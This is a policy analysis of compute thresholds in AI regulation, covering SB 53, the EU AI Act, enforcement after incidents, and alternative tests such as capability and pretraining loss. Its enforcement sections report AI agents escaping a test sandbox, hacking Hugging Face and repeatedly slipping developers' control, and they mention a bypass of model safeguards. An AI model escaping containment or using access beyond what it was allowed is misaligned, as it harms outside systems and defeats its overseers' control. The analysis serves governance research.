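### What follows for laws set at 10²⁶

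Nesov reads Anthropic's statement as consistent with Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 being above 10²⁶, and several earlier Opus models being below it. If so, Anthropic's largest models make it a frontier developer under California's law, but most of its duties under that law do not cover the smaller Opus models. Businesses may rely on those models just as heavily.

A company could stay in this position for years. California's law covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, so one large run in the past seems to be enough. If the company then learned to train better models with less compute, it would remain a frontier developer, but most of its duties would apply to an old model and none to its best new ones. An equally efficient company that had never passed 10²⁶ would not be a frontier developer.

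Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. According to IT之家, McCandlish attributed this to reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold. However, he was describing another company's models and acknowledged that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data. Anthropic had supported 10²⁶ as a starting point when California was considering SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for models from large developers.

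The disclosure also makes Epoch AI's middle forecast of 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 look high, since one of the leading developers has trained fewer such models than its rate of releases would suggest. Other companies' models may not be as small. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, and if it does, they may need more than 10²⁶ FLOP to reach the same level. A total closer to the low scenario's 10 seems more likely than it did before, but the public evidence is inconclusive.

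Even an exact count would not show how many dangerous models there are. Grok 4 used more pre-training data than any earlier model, according to Transformer, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which were smaller. A list limited to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations could include Grok 4 and leave out a more capable Claude model from 2026.

### Chinese open-weight models

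Epoch AI's mid-2025 list includes four models from Chinese companies: ByteDance's Doubao-pro, Huawei's Pangu Ultra, and Zhipu's GLM-4 and GLM-4-Plus. Epoch estimates that training them took between 1.1 and 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so all four are above the European threshold and well below the American ones.

The leading Chinese open-weight models of 2026 can be placed only roughly. Nesov describes Chinese models as having up to about a trillion parameters in total but using few of them for each token. He suggests that their developers lack the compute to train models with more active parameters, or cannot afford to run them. Only active parameters enter the six-times formula. Assume, for illustration, 40 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens. The estimate is then

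6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

just under the European threshold. With twice as many tokens, or with a large amount of reinforcement learning, the model would be over it.

The conclusion about 10²⁶ is firmer because it depends less on the assumptions. To pass that threshold with 30 trillion tokens, a model would need about 560 billion active parameters, more than half of a trillion-parameter total. Chinese models of the kind Nesov describes are therefore very likely below 10²⁶ unless their later training was enormous. The three state laws and South Korea's decree would not cover them. The EU's systemic-risk rules might, depending on figures that only the developers have.

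The table arranges the models discussed here by the strength of the evidence. It omits the newest OpenAI and Google models because large AI companies usually keep their training compute secret.

| Models | Likely training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Leading Chinese open-weight models of 2026 | Around 10²⁵, on either side | Rough estimate from assumed sizes |
| Llama 3, largest version | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Developer's figure |
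| Most Claude models of 2026 | Below 10²⁶, many far below | Developer's statement |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI, speculative |
| Claude Mythos and Fable models | Above 10²⁶ | Nesov's guess |
| Grok-3 and Grok 4 | About 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI's estimates |

### Runs that nobody announces

Epoch AI can include only models that are publicly known. It thinks the largest models usually become known, though sometimes long after training. That assumption was reasonable when companies released their best models quickly. It is less reliable for models that a company keeps for its own staff, and it fails for a government or company that wants to hide a training run.

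Anthropic's figures worried some readers because several proposed international agreements would find secret projects by monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN argued that this becomes much harder if a leading model needs less than 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 100 days. A run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes fewer than 9,000 over the same period, which are easier to buy discreetly and to house in an ordinary data centre.

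Nesov replied that the answer depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. If Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and newer methods make each operation about three times as effective, a secret project using those methods would still need about 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, and more to match the later Fable 5.2.

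## What compliance records and enforcement cases show

The public record contains nothing about secret training runs and fairly little about even well-known developers. California's SB 53 has applied for eleven months, and the European Commission has had its full powers over model providers for only four months. Outsiders can see the documents that companies chose to publish or sign, and a few cases in which officials acted. The most drastic of those cases, a US federal order in June 2026, did not depend on compute.

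### Published frameworks and the EU Code

California publishes no list of the large developers that have released the safety framework SB 53 requires. Anthropic published its SB 53 framework in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, and keeps it separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Large developers have a reason to put their more ambitious promises elsewhere, because departing from their SB 53 frameworks breaks the law.

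OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also made public safety commitments. But the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies, warned in 2026 that they and Anthropic had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger points, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

A company with no SB 53 framework may be breaking the law, or it may be below the compute or revenue threshold. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out in October 2025 that a model below the compute threshold can still be unsafe. US government testers had found DeepSeek's latest models far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

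In an early accusation under SB 53, a watchdog group claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI disputed the claim, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). The law holds large developers to frameworks they write themselves, so such disputes can depend on how a company worded its framework.

The European record is easier to check because the European Commission lists the companies that have signed its Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's duties for models. Kroet (2025) reported in August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. The list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* is now somewhat shorter, with 21 companies that signed all three chapters, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety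 and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricts innovation. Nvidia and the leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, are also absent. The Chinese companies are the clearest examples of large developers with neither a signature nor a known SB 53 framework.

A company that doesn't sign the Code keeps its duties under the AI Act and loses only the legal certainty that signatories get (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). The Code may not cover most large training runs even with 21 signatories, because many of them are small firms and the safety chapter matters only to the few providers with models above the systemic-risk threshold. Of the twelve developers that Epoch AI linked to models above 10²⁵ FLOP in mid-2025, at least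 four (Meta, ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu) have not signed.

### One company's documents in California and Europe

Anthropic has signed the whole Code and published a California framework, so its case helps show how far the same work serves both regimes. The December 2025 framework covers three of the four named risks that the Code's safety chapter requires signatories to assess: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and models that sabotage their developer's work or escape its control. The fourth, harmful manipulation, is outside SB 53.

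Release reports overlap in a similar way. When they release a model, many developers already publish a system card describing its abilities and safety tests. A developer can include the report SB 53 requires in a larger document such as a system card, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The developer can then reuse the test results and the description of outside evaluators' work in the report that the Code requires for the Commission's AI Office.

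The European file must contain more, including the model's training compute, and the developer sends the full version to the AI Office but doesn't have to publish it. A company that has prepared this file therefore has most of what it needs for California, except the regular summaries of risks from internal use, while a company that starts with California's requirements has much more left to do to meet the European ones.

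### Who should have heard about the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack, AI agents left the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* dates the start of the attack to 9 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, before the public knew who was responsible. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

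| Authority | Rule | Did OpenAI owe a report? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 | Probably not | 15 days after discovery |
| European Commission | AI Act and Code of Practice | Disputed | "Without undue delay" under the Act, five days under the Code for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| New York and Illinois authorities | State frontier AI laws | No, the laws take effect in 2027 | 72 hours |
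| US federal agencies | No AI-specific reporting law | No | None |

KQED gives two reasons why California required no report. SB 53 covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety test that OpenAI was running. The second reason is less certain. The exclusion belongs to a separate category of incident, which requires no injury and covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This category leaves out behaviour in a test "designed to elicit" it. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so a lawyer could argue that the test was not designed to elicit deception and the exclusion did not apply. The state would still have had to show both deception and the increased catastrophic risk.

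McCandlish gives a separate explanation, that SB 53 missed the incident because of its 10²⁶ threshold, but OpenAI has not published the compute figures needed to check it. Both explanations may be right, in which case lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would have brought the models under the law without making the break-in reportable. New York and Illinois largely copied California's approach, so a similar break-in in 2027 might not be reportable in any of the three states.

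In Europe, the Code gives providers five days to report an incident after they become aware of it. OpenAI knew by 21 July, so its deadline was 26 July at the latest. On 23 July, a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had sent a notification, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. If OpenAI traced the attack to its own test on 18 July or later, it met the deadline.

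Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Commission officials, however, said that OpenAI had informed them privately before going public, as had Anthropic, which had found similar incidents of its own, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

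Both accounts could be accurate, since the Commission may have known a little earlier than Parliament and the public. But the Commission has not published OpenAI's notice or its date, so the only evidence that the notice came first is the officials' word. Benifei's stronger point is that the Commission depended on OpenAI to tell it.

### Europe's powers since August 2026

The Commission had also depended on companies for access to models. In May 2026, OpenAI offered it access to a new cybersecurity model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had produced no such offer, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. Since 2 August, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, require access to them, order corrective measures and impose fines. It has also opened channels for complaints from the public and from companies that build on others'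 models, and for confidential reports from whistleblowers, which could reveal information that a provider would rather not disclose.

In October, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use their models. Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act applies, because it generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

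The objection is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the unreleased model. The US government had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch by 8 July, the day before the attack began. If OpenAI was already offering GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU, it had systemic-risk duties throughout that model's life, and the question of testing before release applies only to the unreleased model.

The Commission has found no breach so far. Bloomberg's sources say it may open formal investigations of both companies in December or January, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The sources suggest the Commission could treat the break-ins as failures of risk assessment during internal research. This would test the reading of the Act that most coverage of internal models depends on.

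### California's suit and the other states

States with no compute threshold also responded to the incident. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August. Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states demanding answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026). California served its own subpoena in October. OpenAI has therefore had to answer several authorities about one incident, although it was probably not required to report it to any of the states at the time.

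On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleged, OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He sued under two general laws that have no compute threshold. One claim alleges unfair competition, based partly on allegedly misleading statements about safety. The other alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large.

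The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 for each of the two named OpenAI entities. SB 53 allows up to $1 million for a single violation. The state's other demands could cost OpenAI much more. It wants the court to order the company to change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

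OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company also said it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims. If California wins, general law will have covered a case that the state's frontier AI law missed, but only after the harm and months of investigation.

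### Incidents that companies look for and report

Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models entered outside systems without permission, while OpenAI has reported 80 losses of control. The two figures measure different things, and both depend on how hard each company looked. Suppose two companies each have 100 incidents. If one detects and reports 80, while the other detects ten and reports five, the more careful company will appear 16 times worse.

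In its first search after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 test runs and found three incidents, or about one in 47,000. That rate applies only to tests like those it reviewed, and Anthropic later disclosed a fourth case. Outsiders cannot estimate a rate for a company that has published neither incidents nor the extent of its search. When KQED wrote about the break-in, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such failures. Meta disclosed one within weeks, so its earlier silence was not evidence that its models were under control.

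The Hugging Face break-in was a serious incident that SB 53 probably did not require anyone to report. This one well-documented case is enough to show that the law's reporting requirement has a gap. To measure how large the gap is, regulators would need reports from every covered developer under one definition. A managing director at LawAI, a legal research institute, similarly argued that voluntary reports had proved insufficient and that governments need mandatory reporting and the power to investigate.

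### Models withdrawn by federal order

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government applied export controls to both. Anthropic had to deny access to all foreign nationals, including those in the United States. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the two share an underlying model but have different safeguards, so the order probably concerned a single training run for the purposes of compute thresholds.

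The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says its tests showed that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. If so, the order treated Fable 5 more strictly than other models with the same ability. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the government has published no reasons against it. On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable 5, after Anthropic had trained a new filter against the reported method.

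The government never published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concludes that officials most likely relied on a 2018 export-control law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. The department often uses such letters for chip exports to China, but it had never before applied one to every foreign national in the world.

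Meanwhile, the government was developing a voluntary scheme for access to models before release. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners receive it. A classified test of hacking ability determines which models count as "covered frontier models". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or officials drew the criteria too narrowly. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but have kept it secret.

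Critics call the result a licensing system in practice. They point to OpenAI, which limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, two weeks after the order against Anthropic. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the order against Anthropic is an implicit threat to other developers. The think tank is progressive and often criticises the administration, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the other side of US politics, reached much the same conclusion in June. However, the executive order says that it authorises no mandatory licensing, and OpenAI agreed to the request. A refusal would better show whether such requests are binding in practice, but so far there is no public example of one.

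Discretion has some advantages over a compute threshold. Officials acted within three days of a release, and they could do the same with a dangerous model trained on far less than 10²⁵ FLOP. But outsiders cannot measure the scheme's coverage because they do not know which models it includes. Developers cannot plan for it either, and Wilson Sonsini notes that they have little ability to challenge a decision that their model is covered. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that US export rules have long published technical limits, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping the government's own methods classified. Officials could likewise publish a compute or capability screen and keep their hacking tests secret.

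The scheme might also interfere with European enforcement. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists as unknown whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a developer could have to choose between keeping its arrangement with Washington and meeting a demand for access from the AI Office. Washington also could not withdraw a Chinese open-weight model, because the United States has no means of shutting it off, as National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* observes.

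### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord with President Trump. It calls for internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump described it as morally binding. The companies already followed several of its practices, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026).

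The accord and the EU Code cover only companies that sign them, so a company can stay outside no matter how large its training runs are. The two have quite different signatories.

| Developer | EU Code of Practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | All chapters | Signed |
| xAI | Safety and Security chapter only | Signed |
| Meta, Nvidia | Not signed | Signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI | All chapters | Not signed |
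| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot | Not signed | Not signed |

The accord adds most for Meta, which had refused to join the European Code, and Nvidia, which had not joined it. For Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, it largely repeats promises they had made elsewhere. It does not cover the Chinese developers.

CNA (2026) reports that on 3 December the White House and the companies set dates for several steps. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for monitoring whether its models enter computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls and "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

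The auditors would start about a year before the Illinois audits begin, and a company could probably use the same firm for both if the firm meets the Illinois independence rules. Unlike the Illinois law, the published milestones do not require a public version of the auditor's report, so an auditor could find serious problems that the public never learns about.

The accord has no penalties of its own, but a state could sue a signatory that falsely told customers it was keeping its public safety promise. The claim would be similar to California's against OpenAI, which rests partly on allegedly misleading safety statements.

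## How to set a coverage threshold

A coverage threshold exempts every training run below it. Governments often exempt small businesses from taxes and regulations in the same way, and two US federal statutes require agencies to consider doing so, according to Bradford's *Does Size Matter?* (2004). Economists have worked out which quantities determine the best exemption. Nobody can yet measure them well for AI, but lawmakers can at least know which quantities they are guessing when they choose a threshold.

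### What an exemption saves and what it costs

An exemption makes sense if some compliance costs are the same for every run, however small. Writing a safety framework, for example, takes about as much work for a modest model as for a huge one. If developers trained the same models whatever the law said, the best threshold would be easy to describe. Keen and Mintz (2004), in *The optimal threshold for a value-added tax*, derive a rule for firms of fixed size by weighing tax revenue against the cost of collecting it. A similar rule for training runs is

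T = K / Δh,

where T is the threshold, K is the fixed cost of applying the rules to one run, and Δh is the expected harm that the rules prevent per unit of compute. Suppose K is $5 million, and the rules reduce expected harm from $1.5 million to $0.5 million for each unit of 10²⁵ FLOP. Then Δh is $1 million and the threshold is 5 units. Covering a run of 3 units would cost $5 million and prevent only $3 million of harm, while covering a run of 8 units would prevent $8 million. (These figures are invented, and real risk does not rise in proportion to compute.)

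In *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, Kaplow (2017) models firms that can change their size in response to the law. Regulated output still causes some harm, but less per unit than unregulated output. The most efficient firms produce well above the threshold and comply. The least efficient stay below it, as they would without the law. Firms in between would like to produce more but stop exactly at the threshold to avoid the rules.

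Raising the threshold has two effects in this model. Some firms that used to comply now shrink to the threshold, and the firms already there grow a little. At the best threshold, the effects on society cancel out. For training runs, the condition is

m × (h_R × q − h_N × T) + n × (v − h_N) = 0.

Here h_R and h_N are the harm per unit of compute with and without regulation. For each unit the threshold rises, m developers each give up a run of size q for a smaller one. Another n developers are already at the threshold, and one more unit of compute is worth an average of v to each of them, net of its cost.

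Suppose that developers who want up to 2 units more than the threshold would rather shrink than comply, and that there is one developer for each unit of desired size. Then m is 1 and n is 2. Let v be $2.5 million. At the old threshold of 5 units, the developer on the verge of shrinking wants a run of 7 units. The expected harm would be $3.5 million if it complied, but is $7.5 million if it does an unregulated run of 5 units, a loss of $4 million. The two developers at the threshold would each gain $2.5 million from another unit and cause $1.5 million of harm, for a combined net benefit of $2 million. The loss is larger, so the threshold is too high. At 3 units, the loss and the benefit are both $2 million, so 3 is the best threshold. All developers that want more than 5 units then comply, and these are the developers the simple rule was meant to cover.

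Compliance costs don't appear in this condition. A developer on the verge of shrinking saves as much in compliance costs as it loses by training a smaller model, so the two cancel and only the harm to others remains. Compliance costs still matter indirectly, because they determine which developers shrink. Kaplow therefore finds that more expensive rules do not always justify a higher threshold. If unregulated activity is harmful enough, it can be best to have no exemption.

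Dharmapala, Slemrod and Wilson (2011), in *Tax policy and the missing middle*, derive a related condition for taxes. If collecting tax from each firm costs the government A, the government should raise the cutoff until exempting one more firm increases the industry's production costs by A. The cutoff leaves a range of sizes just above it in which no firm operates, the "missing middle" of the title. In the example with a threshold of 3 units, there would be no runs between 3 and 5 units.

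### Staying below the line

Some firms stay small to avoid taxes and rules. Research cited by Dharmapala and colleagues found that when Japan introduced a value-added tax in 1989 with special treatment for firms with sales below 500 million yen, firms clustered just under that figure. Kaplow cites evidence that some US companies stayed small to avoid stricter financial reporting rules, and that their reports were worse than those of slightly larger companies.

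*Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) describes a study that estimated regulatory costs from the number of companies clustered just below certain size thresholds. If compliance were free, companies would have no reason to stay below the thresholds. An AI regulator could use the same method, but only if developers reported the compute of models below its threshold.

Shrinking a training run to avoid regulation can also reduce harm. With a threshold of 3 units, a developer that replaces a regulated run of 12 units with an unregulated run of 3 reduces expected harm from $6 million to $4.5 million. In Kaplow's model, the best exemption may even be one under which no firm is regulated and all the benefit comes from firms staying small enough to be exempt.

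This benefit is less likely with AI, because a developer can reduce its official compute total without making its model much weaker. It can distil a larger model, use synthetic data that does not count toward the total, or adopt a more efficient algorithm. If the developer that wanted 7 units gets the same capabilities from 5, its expected harm without regulation is $10.5 million rather than $7.5 million. This supports a lower threshold than Kaplow's condition gives.

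Developers exempt from the safety rules may also be the hardest to hold responsible after harm occurs, if they have few assets. Kaplow notes that fines and lawsuits tend to work less well against small firms, which may be unable to pay.

### Why no fixed number stays right

A threshold set today will soon be out of date because developers learn to get more from each operation. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The compute used in the largest runs has also grown, at times about fivefold a year. The table shows where a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to move if both rates continued and all developers' runs grew at the same pace.

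| Aim | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover models of the same capability | 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Cover the same number of models | 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |

After two years, the two thresholds differ by a factor of 900. A capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need less than even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 15 months.

Whether the threshold should fall or rise depends on the law's purpose. It has to fall if lawmakers want to keep a known ability, such as help with biological weapons, from spreading unchecked, and rise with the largest runs if they want a small office to study the newest risks. In the simple formula, a sixfold improvement in efficiency multiplies the harm per unit of compute by six, so the threshold falls from 5 units to about 0.8. But that assumes a given capability stays equally dangerous. A model that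 finds software flaws does less damage once companies have used similar models to fix them, so the threshold may not need to fall as fast as efficiency improves.

The rate of efficiency improvement is also uncertain. If efficiency only tripled each year, the capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would still take 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years. Efficiency could also improve much more than sixfold a year. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki writes that AI could conceivably help produce an avalanche of improvements in pre-training as soon as 2027. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe how a developer could use a regulated model to discover a more efficient design, then train an equally powerful successor with too little compute to meet the law's threshold.

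### Moving the threshold with the largest run

A threshold set at, say, a tenth of the largest training run would keep the regulator's workload fairly steady and focus attention on the models people have the least experience with.

The drawback is that one developer's decision changes everyone else's duties. The largest known run is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which puts the threshold at 5 × 10²⁵. If a company then trained a model with 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10²⁶, and new models similar to almost every model known today would be exempt, though no safer than before. This would happen even if the larger run produced a mediocre model.

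Lawmakers could instead set the threshold relative to the most capable model, but the leader changes often. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and the typical leader lasted about seven weeks. A developer planning a training run of several months could not know what the threshold would be when the run ended. Setting the threshold once a year would solve that problem, but a new model that matched last year's leader could still be exempt.

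### Adding a cost or revenue test

Legislators added a cost test to California's vetoed SB 1047 because critics feared that its threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cover more and more ordinary developers as computing became cheaper. To be covered, a training run also had to cost more than $100 million. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler used in 2024, that sum bought about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If a dollar buys twice as much computation every two years, $100 million would buy about 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026, and the cost test would have raised the effective threshold to nearly three times the original 10²⁶ without a new vote.

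This protects start-ups from a rule written for large companies. But it also worsens the drift in capability, because a run that costs less or uses fewer operations is not necessarily less dangerous. Revenue is an even weaker guide to risk, as the well-funded start-up shows.

A law that applies only to developers with both a large training run and high revenue covers fewer developers than the compute test alone. If meeting either test is enough, the law covers more, including rich companies that train with less compute. Requiring both spares small firms from costly duties, while requiring either suits a simple duty such as sending a notice.

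### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage mainly on the company. Their sample text covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They stress that the figure is illustrative.

The best argument for a company-wide rule is that many dangers do not come from any one model. A spy can steal a company's valuable training method, or an employee can sabotage its safety systems. A company can also run hundreds of small models together, none of which is over a compute threshold. A company-wide rule can deal with all of these. It also avoids arguments about when a modified model becomes a new one, and a company's total spending is probably harder to disguise than the compute used to train one model.

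A company might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that such a split would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. Accountants could still disagree about the total, because an engineer may split the week between research and a commercial product.

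A more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies that spend far less. If methods improve sixfold a year, a result that costs $1 billion in compute today would cost about $28 million in two years, even without cheaper chips. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for how to regulate such developers. They argue that the largest firms would still need special rules, which is plausible but does not settle how to regulate those that spend less.

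They also mention a compromise in which one large run brings the whole company under the law. In the earlier example of a company with one model of 20 × 10²⁵ FLOP and three of 5 × 10²⁵, most duties under California's law apply only to the first model. The compromise would cover all four, so it would include the most capable model even if that were one of the smaller ones. It would largely solve the problem raised by Anthropic's compute disclosure and would require only a modest change to the state laws.

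### Testing capability

Capability tests measure what lawmakers most want to know, and developers already use them. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some companies' safety frameworks specify in advance which abilities would be intolerable without safeguards. To test whether a model helps with biological weapons, for example, researchers could ask novices to simulate the main steps with and without the model, then compare their success rates.

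These tests come too late for duties that should begin before training. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that if a dangerous result brings a developer under the law, developers have a reason not to look for one. Lawmakers could stop developers from avoiding the law by not testing if they required tests for every model above a low compute threshold. Developers could still test half-heartedly, which is a reason to let outsiders repeat some of the tests.

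The results can also be very imprecise. The evaluation group METR rates a model by how long the programming tasks it can complete would take a human. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little basis for an upper limit. If the law had set a threshold of 10 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether the model exceeded it.

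Combined scores have narrower uncertainty intervals but are still uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of about 154 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. *General capability* (Lewis 2026) raises the deeper objection that no scale exists on which each extra point means the same improvement in ability, as each degree does for temperature. This is a serious problem for a rule that covers every model within ten points of the leader. It matters less for a fixed pass mark, which only has to separate models that can do something dangerous from those that cannot.

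### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss, measured before reinforcement learning begins, is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better. Pachocki reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on OpenAI's main test data. When OpenAI reached about 0.76, its model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Developers might have to find a better way to monitor models' reasoning before crossing one of the proposed common limits.

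A more efficient pre-training algorithm lowers loss even if the run is no larger, so a threshold based on loss would not become outdated in the same way as one based on compute. Pachocki also thinks loss will remain informative after models have mastered today's benchmarks.

Kaplan's reply relies largely on OpenAI's own models. The table lists their losses and their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as IT之家 reports them.

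| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A threshold at 0.89 would cover GPT-4.5 but not o3, which scored 12 points higher. The difference comes largely from reinforcement learning, which can add much ability while barely changing the loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the same pattern in Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly the same loss even though their scores rose from 130 to 140. Pachocki had already acknowledged that loss misses the gains from reasoning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in pre-training despite being almost three years apart.

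Kaplan warns that developers could also manipulate the figure by changing their training methods so that the reported loss gets worse but the model does not (凤凰网, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026). A law could not currently set one number for all developers, because OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different data and in different units. A regulator would need its own test text, kept secret so that developers could not train on it.

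Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. The objection is stronger against a ceiling than against a trigger, because a company forbidden to lower its loss has to find other ways to make progress, while one that only has to file a report can continue pre-training.

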